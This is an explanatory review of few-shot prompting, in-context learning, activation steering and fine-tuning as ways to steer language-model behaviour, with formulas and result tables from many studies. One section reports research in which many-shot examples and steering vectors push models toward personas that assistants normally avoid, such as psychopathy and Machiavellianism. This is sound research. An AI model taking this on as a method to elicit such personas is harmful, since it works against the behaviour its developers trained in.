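# Few-shot and meta-learning methods for steering language-model behaviour

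## What it means to steer a model with a few examples

Few-shot steering means changing how a language model behaves by giving it a small number of worked examples. The examples usually go in the prompt for each request, but they can also be used in a short round of further training. Researchers in meta-learning prepare models for this round by training them on many tasks, so that the models can learn a new task from only a few examples. Companies and researchers use these methods to set an assistant's tone, the format of its answers, the character it plays or the values it expresses. Here, "steering" means deliberately changing a model's behaviour by any method, although some researchers use the word only for one technique, activation steering.

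### Prompts, context windows and weights

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text, given the text so far. The pieces are tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Anthropic's *Glossary*, from the company that makes the Claude models, puts a token at about 3.5 English characters. To write an answer, the model picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the step. In the notation of Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, the probability of a whole output y, given an input x, is the product of these steps:

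Pr_θ(y | x) = Pr_θ(y₁ | x) · Pr_θ(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · Pr_θ(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The input x is the prompt, which is everything the model receives, including instructions, examples and any earlier conversation. The context window is the maximum amount of text the model can process at once. The symbol θ stands for the weights, the billions of numbers that the model learns in training and that normally stay fixed while people use it. To produce an output, the model also computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, which depend on the text it is processing.

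A language model samples its tokens from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Steering therefore makes some answers more likely but seldom guarantees a particular one.

Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Anthropic notes that a model at this stage is not inherently good at following instructions. Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further so that its weights change. An assistant on the market in 2026 has therefore already been trained to respond in a certain way. Anyone who adds examples is adjusting that behaviour, and may have to overcome habits such as praising the user's ideas.

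### One assistant, with and without demonstrations

Suppose a company wants an assistant that gives its answer first, says plainly when it is unsure, and does not flatter. The cheapest thing to try is an instruction alone, which is a zero-shot prompt:

> Give your answer in the first sentence. If you are unsure, say so plainly. Do not flatter the user.

Developers usually put such text in a system prompt, which precedes whatever the user types. A few-shot prompt keeps the instruction and adds demonstrations, each of which pairs an input with the output the company wants. Three invented demonstrations follow.

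| Input | Wanted output |
|---|---|
| Can I freeze cooked rice? | Yes. Cool it quickly, freeze it the same day, and reheat it until it steams. |
| Will my landlord let me pay the rent late? | I don't know. Your lease may allow a few days' grace, so check it before you ask. |
| I've opened my novel with "The night was as dark as night." Is it any good? | No. The line compares night with itself. Say what the dark hid instead. |

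The user's real question, x, comes after the third pair, and the model continues from there. If I is the instruction, the model now draws its answer from Pr_θ(y | I, x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, x₃, y₃, x) instead of Pr_θ(y | I, x). The weights θ are the same in both expressions. In-context learning is a change in behaviour that comes from the contents of the prompt alone.

The instruction leaves open how blunt "plainly" should be and whether "that's a brave idea" counts as flattery. The demonstrations clarify both, since the admission of ignorance takes three words and the verdict on the novel is "No". *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point about people. Someone asked to make a table of world records in the 200-metre dash may not know what it should contain or how to lay it out, even after a careful explanation.

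But demonstrations are ambiguous too. All three answers above are shorter than twenty words and end with a piece of advice. The company may have wanted neither feature, and nothing in the three pairs distinguishes the intended features from the accidental ones. Keeping the instruction alongside the examples narrows the possibilities because it specifies which features matter.

### Where examples can act

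The same three pairs could change the assistant's behaviour through the model's input, its activations or its weights. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares methods that act on each. In the table, h stands for the activations at some point inside the model, v for a vector computed from examples, and α for how strongly an engineer applies that vector.

| Where the examples act | What changes | Main cost | How long the effect lasts |
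|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Demonstrations join the input x | Extra tokens in every request | While the demonstrations stay in the prompt |
| Activations | h becomes h + αv | Access to the model's internals, and a search for a v and an α that work | While the engineer keeps adding the vector |
| Weights | θ becomes θ′ | Data, computing and testing before use | Until someone restores the earlier weights |

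The three demonstrations add about 370 characters, or just over 100 tokens, to each prompt. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* costs $8 per million input tokens, so the demonstrations add about $850 to the cost of a million requests. If the provider has already processed the same opening text and cached it, rereading it costs $0.20 per million tokens, and the demonstrations add about $21. Cost is therefore rarely an obstacle to using a handful of short examples, but it matters more for a prompt with hundreds of long ones.

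The context window used to be the tighter limit. According to the timeline in *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026), the largest window grew from 2,048 tokens in OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 to 100,000 in Claude 2 in 2023 and a million in Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro in early 2024. GPT-3's window could have held fewer than sixty demonstrations as short as those above. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, released in September 2026, also has a million-token window, which could hold about 28,000 of them. This growth made many-shot prompting, which uses dozens to thousands of demonstrations, practical.

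Prompting needs no training or special access, and anyone can undo it by deleting text, but its effects can be inconsistent. Ostermann and colleagues rate prompting well on data, computing, ease of use and reversibility, but find mixed evidence on whether it is reliable, carries over to new situations and leaves other behaviour unchanged. They note that it is sensitive to phrasing and to the order of the examples. They based their ratings on earlier work, not new experiments, and describe them as indicative.

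Activation steering uses examples outside the prompt. An engineer might run the model on flattering and on plain answers, take the average difference between the two sets of activations, and add or subtract that difference while the model is responding. This requires access to the model's internals, which most commercial services don't provide. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) calls such access invasive and adds that the method often needs a preliminary search for the right vectors. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, report that activation steering methods often do worse than prompting. They found that a prompt changes activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, a pattern that the popular steering methods do not reproduce. When they trained small models to imitate this pattern, the results compared favourably with prompting on two benchmarks,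 one of them for personas.

Fine-tuning suits a change that should hold for every user and every request. Ostermann and colleagues say it reliably improves what it targets, but needs a lot of data and computing and risks catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages abilities the model already had. Less demanding variants train a small set of additional weights and leave the original ones alone, so an engineer can remove the addition later. Fine-tuning is poorly suited to a service that has to change character from one conversation to the next. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* makes this point about customer-service bots and tutors.

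The choice often depends on who owns the model. Anthropic does not currently offer fine-tuning through the Claude API, which other companies' software uses to access its models, though it invites interested customers to ask. A company that builds its assistant on Claude can therefore normally steer it only through the prompt. A company that runs an open model on its own machines can use any of the three routes or combine them.

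### Teaching a task and steering a behaviour

Most research on few-shot prompting has studied whether examples help a model get things right. The textbook by Xiao and Zhu is typical in illustrating the method with grammar correction, labelling sentences as positive or negative, and translating short phrases. Each task has a right answer, or something close to one, so testers can measure how well the examples teach it by how much more often the model produces that answer.

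Steering a behaviour means changing the manner of a model's answers or the values they express. If a user asks for 15% of 80, the answer is 12 whether the assistant gives it in the first sentence or the fifth, and whether or not it praises the question. Checking answers against a key doesn't detect these differences, so somebody has to define the behaviour, decide what counts as an instance of it and judge the outputs. Two careful judges may disagree about whether a sentence flatters the user.

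A model can achieve one kind of success without the other. An assistant that replies only "13" has answered first and has not flattered, but its answer is wrong. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) tested models with and without an assigned persona and scored style separately from performance. With a persona, most models scored higher overall on carrying out the task, but their accuracy on a strict test of following instructions consistently fell. The study could not score style without a persona, because its style measures only made sense relative to one. The personas were not demonstrations, so the result is little evidence of how well examples work, but it does show why one overall score is not enough to judge a steered model.

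The assistant in the running case should answer first and avoid flattery, which are matters of manner that a reader can check from the text alone. It should also say "I don't know" at the right moments, which is harder because it depends on which questions the model can answer correctly. The landlord example shows how to word an admission of ignorance but gives very little guidance on when to make one, so a model could copy the wording and still use it on questions it could have answered. Testing this behaviour requires questions with known answers as well as a judgement of tone.

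### Two origins: meta-learning and GPT-3

Preparing a model to learn from few examples predates today's assistants. Finn, Abbeel and Levine introduced MAML in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (2017). The method trains a model's starting weights on many tasks so that the model can learn a new task with a few small updates computed from a few examples. They described this as making the model easy to fine-tune. They tested MAML on image classification, regression and reinforcement learning (training by reward), but not on language models.

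Three years later Brown and colleagues, at OpenAI, showed that a large enough language model could adapt to examples without any change to its weights. They trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, to predict the next token in ordinary text, then tested it on more than two dozen sets of language problems. They presented each problem with no demonstrations, with one, or with as many as fit in the context window, typically 10 to 100, drawn at random from the benchmark's training data. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on five of the benchmarks.

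| Benchmark | No demonstrations | One | Few |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| WebQuestions (factual questions) | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 |
| HellaSwag (choosing an ending) | 78.9 | 78.1 | 79.3 |

At the time, researchers usually achieved such scores by fine-tuning models on thousands of labelled examples or more. With demonstrations alone, GPT-3 beat the 60.5% scored by the best fine-tuned model that answered TriviaQA from memory. It came close to the comparable score of 44.7% on WebQuestions, but trailed fine-tuned models on Natural Questions and HellaSwag. It still did poorly on some problems, such as judging whether one sentence implies another. Brown and colleagues also trained seven smaller versions and found that the gap between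 zero-shot and few-shot results often widened as the models grew.

Some of this evidence about tasks also bears on behaviour. A LAMBADA passage can continue in many sensible ways, but the test accepts only the word that ended the original. The few-shot prompts presented each passage as a sentence with a blank and a single word to fill it, and the team says these demonstrations let GPT-3 infer that it should give exactly one word. The examples seem to have taught a convention for answering more than any skill at reading. A single demonstration scored below none at all. The zero-shot prompts used a different layout, though, so comparisons with them are not perfectly clean. The big jump on WebQuestions may have a similar source, since the team suggests that the questions, or the style of their answers, were unlike what GPT-3 had seen in training.

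GPT-3 was also a base model, without the later training that teaches an assistant to follow instructions. Demonstrations had to make up for that, so these gains are a poor guide to how much three examples will add to a clear instruction in a 2026 assistant.

Brown and colleagues presented their result as a form of meta-learning. Training on a vast and varied body of text corresponds to MAML's training on many tasks, and in-context learning corresponds to the quick adaptation that follows. Unlike MAML, GPT-3 adapts without changing its weights. The team left open whether GPT-3 learned anything new from its demonstrations or only recognised a task it had already seen in training. They thought the answer might vary by task, since unscrambling words or defining nonsense words looked like learning on the spot, while translation must have come from training.

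## How examples in a prompt change what a model does

The most developed explanation of in-context learning since Brown and colleagues' experiments with GPT-3 treats the examples in a prompt as evidence. On this account, a model is trained on many kinds of text, and the examples indicate which of those kinds better predict what comes next. This idea leads to a formula for how many examples it takes to bring out a behaviour.

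### Examples as evidence

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) started from the fact that documents are coherent. A recipe stays a recipe throughout, so a model has to infer what kind of document it is reading to predict the text well. They called this hidden property a latent concept. The demonstrations in a prompt also share a concept, which the model can infer in the same way.

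Let c be a concept and x the prompt. The probability of an output y is then an average over concepts, in which each concept counts for as much as the prompt makes it probable:

Pr(y | x) = Σ_c Pr(y | c) · Pr(c | x)

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, supplies the last term. For two rival concepts, c and c′, it comes down to a multiplication:

Pr(c | x) / Pr(c′ | x) = [Pr(c) / Pr(c′)] · [Pr(x | c) / Pr(x | c′)]

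The left side is the posterior odds, the odds of c against c′ after the model has processed the prompt. The first ratio on the right is the prior odds, which come from training. The second measures how much better c accounts for the prompt than c′ does. Researchers often call Pr(c | x) the model's "belief" in c, a term that does not imply that the model holds opinions.

The assistant from the previous section shows how the multiplication works. Let c be "answers first and doesn't flatter" and c′ the assistant's usual manner, and suppose that training favours c′ by 100 to 1. The reply about freezing rice is perhaps twice as likely under c as under c′, since an ordinary assistant might well have written it. Suppose the admission of ignorance about the landlord is five times as likely under c, and the flat "No" to the novelist twenty times. If the examples count as independent evidence, the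 posterior odds are 2 × 5 × 20 / 100, or 2 to 1 in favour of c, a probability of 67%. These numbers are invented, but they show why three examples can be enough to make c more likely than c′, and why the reply to the novelist shifts the odds far more than the reply about rice.

Xie and colleagues proved that an ideal predictor behaves this way under certain conditions. The training text had to come from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are simple random processes that move between unseen states, and the concepts had to be distinguishable from one another. Small networks they trained on synthetic text also learned from examples in the prompt and reproduced some oddities of real models, such as sometimes performing better with no examples than with a few. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) cautions that the proof does not extend to arbitrary prompts in ordinary language.

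Real models also fail some strict tests of Bayesian reasoning. If a set of examples has no natural order, shuffling it should leave an exact Bayesian's predictions unchanged, but it changes a language model's. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) concludes that models cannot be exactly Bayesian, though their predictions may still stay close to Bayesian ones. Another test is whether predictions drift when no new information has arrived. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) reports that Falck and colleagues found models failing this test in 2024 on several synthetic tasks. The Bayesian account is therefore an approximation, to be judged by how well it predicts what models do.

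### A formula for the number of examples

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, turned the approximation into a curve they could fit to data. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication above into a sum, so the log posterior odds equal the log prior odds plus the log of the evidence. They then worked out how the evidence grows with the number of examples, N.

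Suppose every example fits the wanted concept c and contradicts its absence, c′. An ideal reasoner would gain the same amount from each, and the log evidence would grow in proportion to N. Earlier measurements of language models had found diminishing returns instead. The model's surprise at the n-th example falls towards a floor, and the part above the floor shrinks roughly as A/n^α, where A and α are constants. Adding up that part over N examples gives the total evidence:

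A/1^α + A/2^α + … + A/N^α ≈ [A / (1 − α)] · N^(1−α) = γN^(1−α)

The approximation holds for α between 0 and 1, and γ is shorthand for the constant in front.

Activation steering enters as a third term. Bigelow and colleagues assumed that a model represents a concept as a direction among its activations, and that the log odds on the concept rise in a straight line along that direction. Adding a steering vector with strength m then shifts the log odds by a fixed amount, a·m, whatever the prompt contains. In Bayesian terms the vector alters the prior, while the examples supply evidence. The full model is:

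log odds(c | x) = b + γN^(1−α) + a·m

Here b stands for the log prior odds. The symbol α now sets how fast the returns diminish, and m does the job that α did in the previous section's table. To get a probability from the log odds, written L, one computes 1 / (1 + e^(−L)). The result is an S-shaped curve, which starts flat, climbs steeply around 50% and flattens again near 100%. The halfway point, N*, is where the log odds reach zero:

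N* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

This example uses prior odds of 1 to 1,000, so b is −6.9. It sets γ to 1 and α to ½, so the evidence is √N. The table gives the probability of the wanted behaviour, first without steering and then with a vector that adds 2 to the log odds.

| Examples | Evidence (√N) | Probability, no steering | Probability, steering term of +2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.7% |
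| 3 | 1.7 | 0.6% | 4% |
| 24 | 4.9 | 12% | 50% |
| 48 | 6.9 | 50% | 88% |
| 96 | 9.8 | 95% | 99% |

The first 24 examples raise the probability by 12 percentage points and the next 24 by 38. Someone who gave up after three examples because they saw almost no effect would have stopped on the flat part of the curve. The steering vector moves the halfway point from 48 examples to 24. The prior has an even larger effect. If the prior odds are 1 to 10, as for a behaviour the model already shows occasionally, the halfway point comes after about five examples.

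### How well the formula fits

Bigelow and colleagues tested the model on five personas that assistants normally avoid: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each question asked, "Is the following statement something you would say?" and the model had to answer yes or no. The answer that fit the persona was "yes" for half of the statements and "no" for the rest, so always answering "yes" would have matched the persona only half the time. Each prompt contained between 0 and 128 example questions with answers. For each number of examples and each steering strength, the team averaged the results of 100 randomly drawn prompts.

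They fitted the four constants a, b, γ and α separately for each model and persona, leaving out some steering strengths, and then predicted the results at those strengths. The correlation between predicted and observed probabilities averaged 0.98 for Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B, 0.98 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B. The formula also predicted the halfway points well, with correlations of 0.97 for Llama, 0.91 for Qwen and 0.97 for Gemma.

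These fits are very good, but the held-out data were steering strengths, not numbers of examples, so the test does not show that someone could forecast a model's behaviour at a hundred examples from measurements at five and ten. The team also chose behaviours they expected to start rare and to approach 100% within 128 examples. The curve describes an average over many prompts, so a particular set of examples may do better or worse.

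The yes-or-no answers are a bigger limitation for anyone steering an assistant. A reply to the novelist could open with a blunt "No" and end by praising the writer's courage, which would satisfy one part of the company's request and break another. Bigelow and colleagues list the restriction to two-way concepts as a limitation. They also got a correlation of 0.96 on a task with three possible answers, but each answer was still a single label. It is reasonable to look for the S-shape when testing longer replies, but the numbers may be different.

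Model size also affects how many examples are needed. The same formula fitted Llama-3.1-70B's results with a correlation of 0.98, but the model began to match the personas after only a few examples. All of these models date from 2024, and the study included none of the 2026 assistants.

The steering term fails sooner than the other terms. When the team applied very strong vectors, the answers drifted towards chance even after many examples. Steering had no clear effect on Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. The derivation also assumes that the directions for different concepts hardly overlap, but *Stories in Space* (2026) found overlap when steering a model towards sadness also changed a measure of its belief in anger.

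Model activations show some sign of the predicted movement. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) gave models growing lists of first-person statements by one persona and measured how close the activations came to a vector for each of several personas. As the statements accumulated, the activations moved towards the vector for the persona making them.

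### The prompt as an implicit change of weights

Another line of work likens the effect of a prompt to a small round of fine-tuning. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of blocks that each have two main parts. An attention layer brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward layer then processes the result, first multiplying it by a matrix of weights, W. Only the attention layer has direct access to the demonstrations.

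Let q be the token that the model is processing and C the demonstrations before it. Write A(q) for the attention layer's output without the demonstrations and A(C, q) for its output with them. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved that removing the demonstrations and changing the weights can give exactly the same result:

W · A(C, q) = (W + ΔW) · A(q)

ΔW = W · [A(C, q) − A(q)] · A(q)ᵀ / ‖A(q)‖²

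The superscript ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, and ‖A(q)‖ is the length of the vector A(q). Multiplying ΔW by A(q) cancels the denominator and leaves W · [A(C, q) − A(q)], which is exactly what the demonstrations contributed. ΔW is one column multiplied by one row, so it is a rank-1 matrix, the simplest kind of change.

The change is "implicit" because the computer never makes it. The equation describes a different calculation that would have produced the same output. Dherin and colleagues tested the equation on a ten-layer transformer trained to fit straight-line relationships between numbers, and the two calculations agreed to about one part in a million. The implicit changes also resembled those from fine-tuning on the same examples. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) extended the proof to the type of block in Google's Gemma models.

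The equation gives a separate ΔW for each token. Suppose W leaves its input unchanged, A(q) is (1, 0) and the demonstrations turn it into (1, 1). The formula then gives a ΔW that, when added to W, turns (1, 0) into (1, 1) but has no effect on (0, 1). If the next token's attention output is (0, 1), this ΔW won't reproduce any change the demonstrations make there, so the model needs a new one. In general, therefore, no single fixed weight change can exactly replace a prompt, although Dherin and colleagues approximated one in a very small model by combining the changes for many tokens.

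This account and the Bayesian one can both be true of the same model. The Bayesian formula predicts the model's behaviour, and the weight equation describes the arithmetic through which examples affect it. The weight equation holds for any prompt, even a nonsensical one, and even for an untrained network with random weights. It therefore can't explain why examples help a trained model, or how many a given behaviour needs.

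### Induction heads and function vectors

Researchers have also looked for the parts of a network that let examples in a prompt change its output. An attention layer consists of many heads, each of which selects certain earlier tokens and passes on information from them. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever followed it. If "Mrs Dalloway" has appeared once, such a head makes "Dalloway" more likely after the next "Mrs".

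Other heads produce a function vector, a compact summary of the task shown in the demonstrations. An experimenter can average the output of these heads over many prompts for one task, such as naming a country's capital, and add the average to the model's activations on a prompt with no demonstrations. The model then tends to perform the task. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) found that the heads with the largest effect attend most strongly to the outputs in the demonstrations.

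Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the roles of induction heads and function-vector heads by disabling each kind in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion weights, using prompts with ten demonstrations. Some heads scored fairly high on both measures, so they also ran tests that left those heads on. In these tests, disabling induction heads in models with more than a billion weights reduced accuracy about as little as disabling random heads, while disabling function-vector heads reduced it sharply. Many function-vector heads had started out as induction heads earlier in training, so Yin and Steinhardt suggest that the simpler induction mechanism helps the model learn the function-vector mechanism.

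Their tasks had short correct answers, so the result may not hold for tone or persona. The result still fits Bigelow and colleagues' claim that prompts and steering vectors act on the same thing, since demonstrations produce function vectors and an engineer can also add them by hand.

### Learning a new rule or recognising an old one

In the simplest Bayesian account, a model can only choose among concepts it acquired in training. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, similarly concluded from a proof that when the training text is a mixture of tasks, in-context learning is more about identifying a task than learning it. Experiments on small transformers suggest that a network can do both. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) found separate circuits for recognising a process from training and for working out an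 unfamiliar one, and recognition needed fewer examples.

An early experiment on language models seemed to be strong evidence for recognition. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, gave six models, including GPT-3, 16 demonstrations each for tasks such as judging the sentiment of a sentence. They then replaced the correct labels with random ones. Accuracy usually fell by no more than five points, and by 2.6 on average for classification tasks. Other changes often lowered accuracy more. Taking the example sentences from an unrelated source typically lowered it by 3 to 16 points, and using random English words as labels lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted labels in the usual way. The demonstrations seemed to help mostly by showing what the inputs looked like and which answers were available.

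However, random labels are a weak test of whether a model can learn a new rule, because they don't contain one. With two labels, about half of the examples support the ordinary meaning and half support the reverse. In Bigelow and colleagues' formula, the two halves cancel and the model relies on its prior. This would happen whether or not the model could learn the reverse rule from consistent examples.

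Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, flipped every label in the examples, so that "positive" marked negative reviews and "negative" marked positive ones. They scored answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the examples perfectly would get 0%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 mostly followed the flipped labels, and its accuracy fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Small models barely changed their answers, and even the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy fell only to chance.

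Training a model to follow instructions made it less likely to adopt flipped labels from the examples in its prompt. With flipped labels, the accuracy of Google's PaLM fell to 31%, but that of its instruction-trained version, Flan-PaLM, never fell below chance. This matters for assistants, which have all had such training. Instruction training doesn't always prevent the effect, however, since text-davinci-002 had also been trained this way and still followed flipped labels.

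Later work has mostly confirmed that models can learn flipped labels, but with difficulty. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) repeated the comparison on other model families and again found that larger models gave up their priors more readily. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that models usually did significantly worse with flipped labels than with normal ones. But *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that every model it tested, including some with little more than a billion weights, could learn flipped labels on certain tasks.

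The number of examples may explain part of the disagreement. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, gave eight open models up to eight examples with flipped labels and concluded that models of this size cannot redefine their labels. But on one set of film reviews, Llama-3.1-8B scored 90% on the true labels with no examples, and after eight flipped examples it gave the flipped answer to 53% of the questions. The model could have been partway through adopting the new labels, or it could have been confused. Bigelow and colleagues used many more examples in a flipped-label task with financial news, and found that the model did adopt the new labels but needed substantially more examples than it had for the personas.

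This is mostly good news for the company with the blunt assistant. Any assistant was trained on plenty of plain, unflattering prose, so the demonstrations only have to elicit it. A house rule that reverses the meaning of a familiar word, such as using "confirmed" for claims that nobody has checked, would be much harder to teach by example. A new, meaningless label should be easier. When Wei and colleagues replaced "negative" and "positive" with "foo" and "bar", the large models lost very little accuracy.

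### A large test on unfamiliar tasks

When sentiment labels are flipped, a model can still draw on what it knows about reviews. In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, de Wynter (2025) tried to remove that help by testing GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE on nine artificial tasks that used strings of symbols, grids and lists of operations instead of ordinary language. One task was to decide whether a string of binary digits had an even number of zeros, and another was to check whether the second half of a string was the first half reversed. Each model made 1.89 million predictions in the main experiment, from prompts with 0 to 100 examples. Because de Wynter deliberately mislabelled 5% of the cases, a model that had learned a task could score at most about 95%.

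More examples helped on average, and the best results usually came with 50 or 100. The gaps between models and between prompt styles also narrowed as the number of examples grew. Even instructions made of random words ended up working nearly as well as sensible ones, as long as the examples were intact. The examples evidently gave the models information that the instructions had not.

How much the models learned varied widely. The table gives the best average accuracy across the models on the five tasks where de Wynter also trained conventional machine-learning methods, such as decision trees.

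| Task | Language models, best average | Examples in that prompt | Best conventional method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a fixed pattern in a string | 94% | 50 | 87% |
| Check a vending machine's balance | 81% | 10 | 84% |
| Even number of zeros | 80% | 100 | 95% |
| Follow operations on a stack of symbols | 73% | 50 | 72% |
| Detect a reversed string | 61% | 100 | 72% |

The comparison was unequal because the conventional methods had 2,000 training examples. The inconsistency between tasks is more informative. Finding a pattern and checking a route through a maze both need only the simplest class of computing machine, yet the best average was 94% on the first and 63% on the second. A learner that had worked out the rule behind each task should not show such a gap.

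The models also did worse when the test cases came from a different distribution than the examples, for instance when the mazes were a different size. Chain-of-thought prompts gave the best average on four of the nine tasks, but their accuracy fell faster than that of any other style as the test cases moved away from the examples. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is a real but fragile form of learning, which relies more on statistical regularities in the prompt than on the rule that produced them. In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) similarly found that in-context learning in the Pythia family of open models involves more than memorised training text but less than a general symbolic procedure.

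The tasks avoided ordinary language, so the scores are weak evidence of how well examples can change an assistant's tone, which relies heavily on the model's prior knowledge. De Wynter also left out reasoning models, and expects that they would score higher on these tasks but still be inconsistent across tasks and fragile on unfamiliar cases.

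## How many examples to give, from none to hundreds

The best number of examples depends on the task and the model, and for many tasks it is now zero. A few examples are still useful for setting the format of an answer. Hundreds can improve classification, and long lists of worked solutions sometimes help reasoning models with mathematics. But longer prompts cost more, and extra examples can lower accuracy.

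### No examples against a few

For some years, a standard way to improve a model's mathematics was to show it several problems with worked solutions. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether this still works, using models that included several sizes of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3. They tested the models on 1,319 school-level word problems from GSM8K and 5,000 high-school competition problems from MATH. Every prompt told the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box, and some also included up to eight chain-of-thought demonstrations.

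On GSM8K, prompts without demonstrations scored highest when the marking software read the boxed answer in each reply. Demonstrations had seemed to help under an earlier version of the software, which took the last number in each reply as the answer and so marked some correct replies as wrong. Demonstrations reduced these mistakes by giving the model a layout that the software could read. The team also replaced parts of the demonstrations with "xxx" while using the old marking. Demonstrations that kept only the closing phrase "So the answer is" still helped somewhat, but the benefit disappeared without that phrase.

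With the marking corrected, Cheng and colleagues tried seven ways of choosing eight demonstrations. Most did no better than using none, and many did worse. Giving two to eight demonstrations raised GSM8K scores by about 0.2 percentage points at best and nearly always lowered MATH scores. Solutions written by stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max, worked better than the standard ones but seldom beat using no demonstrations. Weaker models, including Llama-3.2-1B and the older Llama-2-7B, did benefit. The team suggests that newer models have already learned this kind of reasoning in training.

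They also conclude that strong models tend to ignore the demonstrations, partly because replacing half of the words in them with "XXX" usually did little harm. One of their results suggests that this conclusion is too strong. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B got almost the same number of problems wrong with eight demonstrations as with none, but only 91 problems were wrong both times. Another 92 were wrong only without demonstrations, and 91 only with them, so the demonstrations changed the outcome on 183 problems, though the changes nearly cancelled out in the average.

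A few examples can still make a large difference when a model's default behaviour is badly wrong. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Delta-KNN*, asked Llama-3.1-8B to detect Alzheimer's disease from people's descriptions of a picture. On one test set, four randomly chosen examples raised its accuracy from 57.6% to 75.7%. Without examples, the model classed every patient correctly but also classed about 85% of the healthy people as patients. The examples, two from patients and two from healthy people, cut that share to about 42%. On a second test set, where the model's errors without examples were more evenly split between the two groups, four random examples did not improve accuracy.

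The effect also varies between models on the same task. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (Dwivedi and Soni, 2026) tested five models on sorting 200 news articles into four categories. The table gives the models' F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and fall with both missed cases and false alarms.

| Model | No examples | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.886 | 0.896 | 0.922 | 0.917 | 0.898 | 0.912 |
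| GPT-4o-mini | 0.845 | 0.825 | 0.875 | 0.871 | 0.891 | 0.897 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.525 | 0.865 | 0.866 | 0.842 | 0.835 | 0.553 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.877 | 0.695 | 0.820 | 0.704 | 0.746 | 0.695 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.907 | 0.757 | 0.635 | 0.715 | 0.785 | 0.781 |

Llama 3.1 8B did poorly without examples but recovered with just one, while Llama 4 Scout and Llama 3.3 70B did worse with any number of examples. The gains for Gemini and GPT-4o-mini were too small to be statistically significant. This study's marking software had a fault too, and fixing it raised some of Llama 3.3 70B's scores by up to 206%.

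The exact shape of each row is not very reliable, because Dwivedi and Soni used one fixed selection of examples for each number, and a dip may reflect a poor selection. With fewer than four examples, at least one of the four categories had no example, which may have steered some models away from that category. Still, neither model size nor a rule of thumb such as "three to five examples" would have predicted the best number for all five models.

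None of the models in Cheng and colleagues' main comparison was a reasoning model in the strict sense, meaning one specially trained to produce a long chain of thought before answering. The best-known warning about giving examples to reasoning models comes from DeepSeek. According to tianpan.co's *Prompting Reasoning Models Differently* (2026), the company found that standard worked examples lowered its reasoning models' performance, so it tests them without any.

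### What the model makers recommend

The official guides differ on whether to start with examples. Anthropic describes examples as one of the most reliable ways to steer format, tone and structure in its *Prompting best practices*, which covers Claude Fable 5.2. It says they also work when the model reasons before answering, and advises presenting each one as a problem, the method to apply and the expected answer. In a June 2026 version of the guide, Anthropic recommended three to five. In 2024 it had gone further, telling users that more examples meant better performance, especially on complex tasks.

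OpenAI is more cautious about giving examples to reasoning models. Its *Reasoning best practices*, written for models such as o3 and o4-mini, advises trying a prompt without examples first and adding a few if the output needs them. A separate help page adds fine-tuning as the next step if examples also fail. OpenAI's more general *Prompt engineering*, updated for GPT-5.5, suggests "a handful" of examples that cover a diverse range of inputs.

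Google favours examples most strongly. *Appendix 03*, an online analysis of its Gemini guide, quotes a recommendation to include them in every prompt. In *Include few-shot examples*, Google Cloud advises users to accompany examples with clear instructions. It also recommends experimenting with the number, since too few may not change a model's behaviour.

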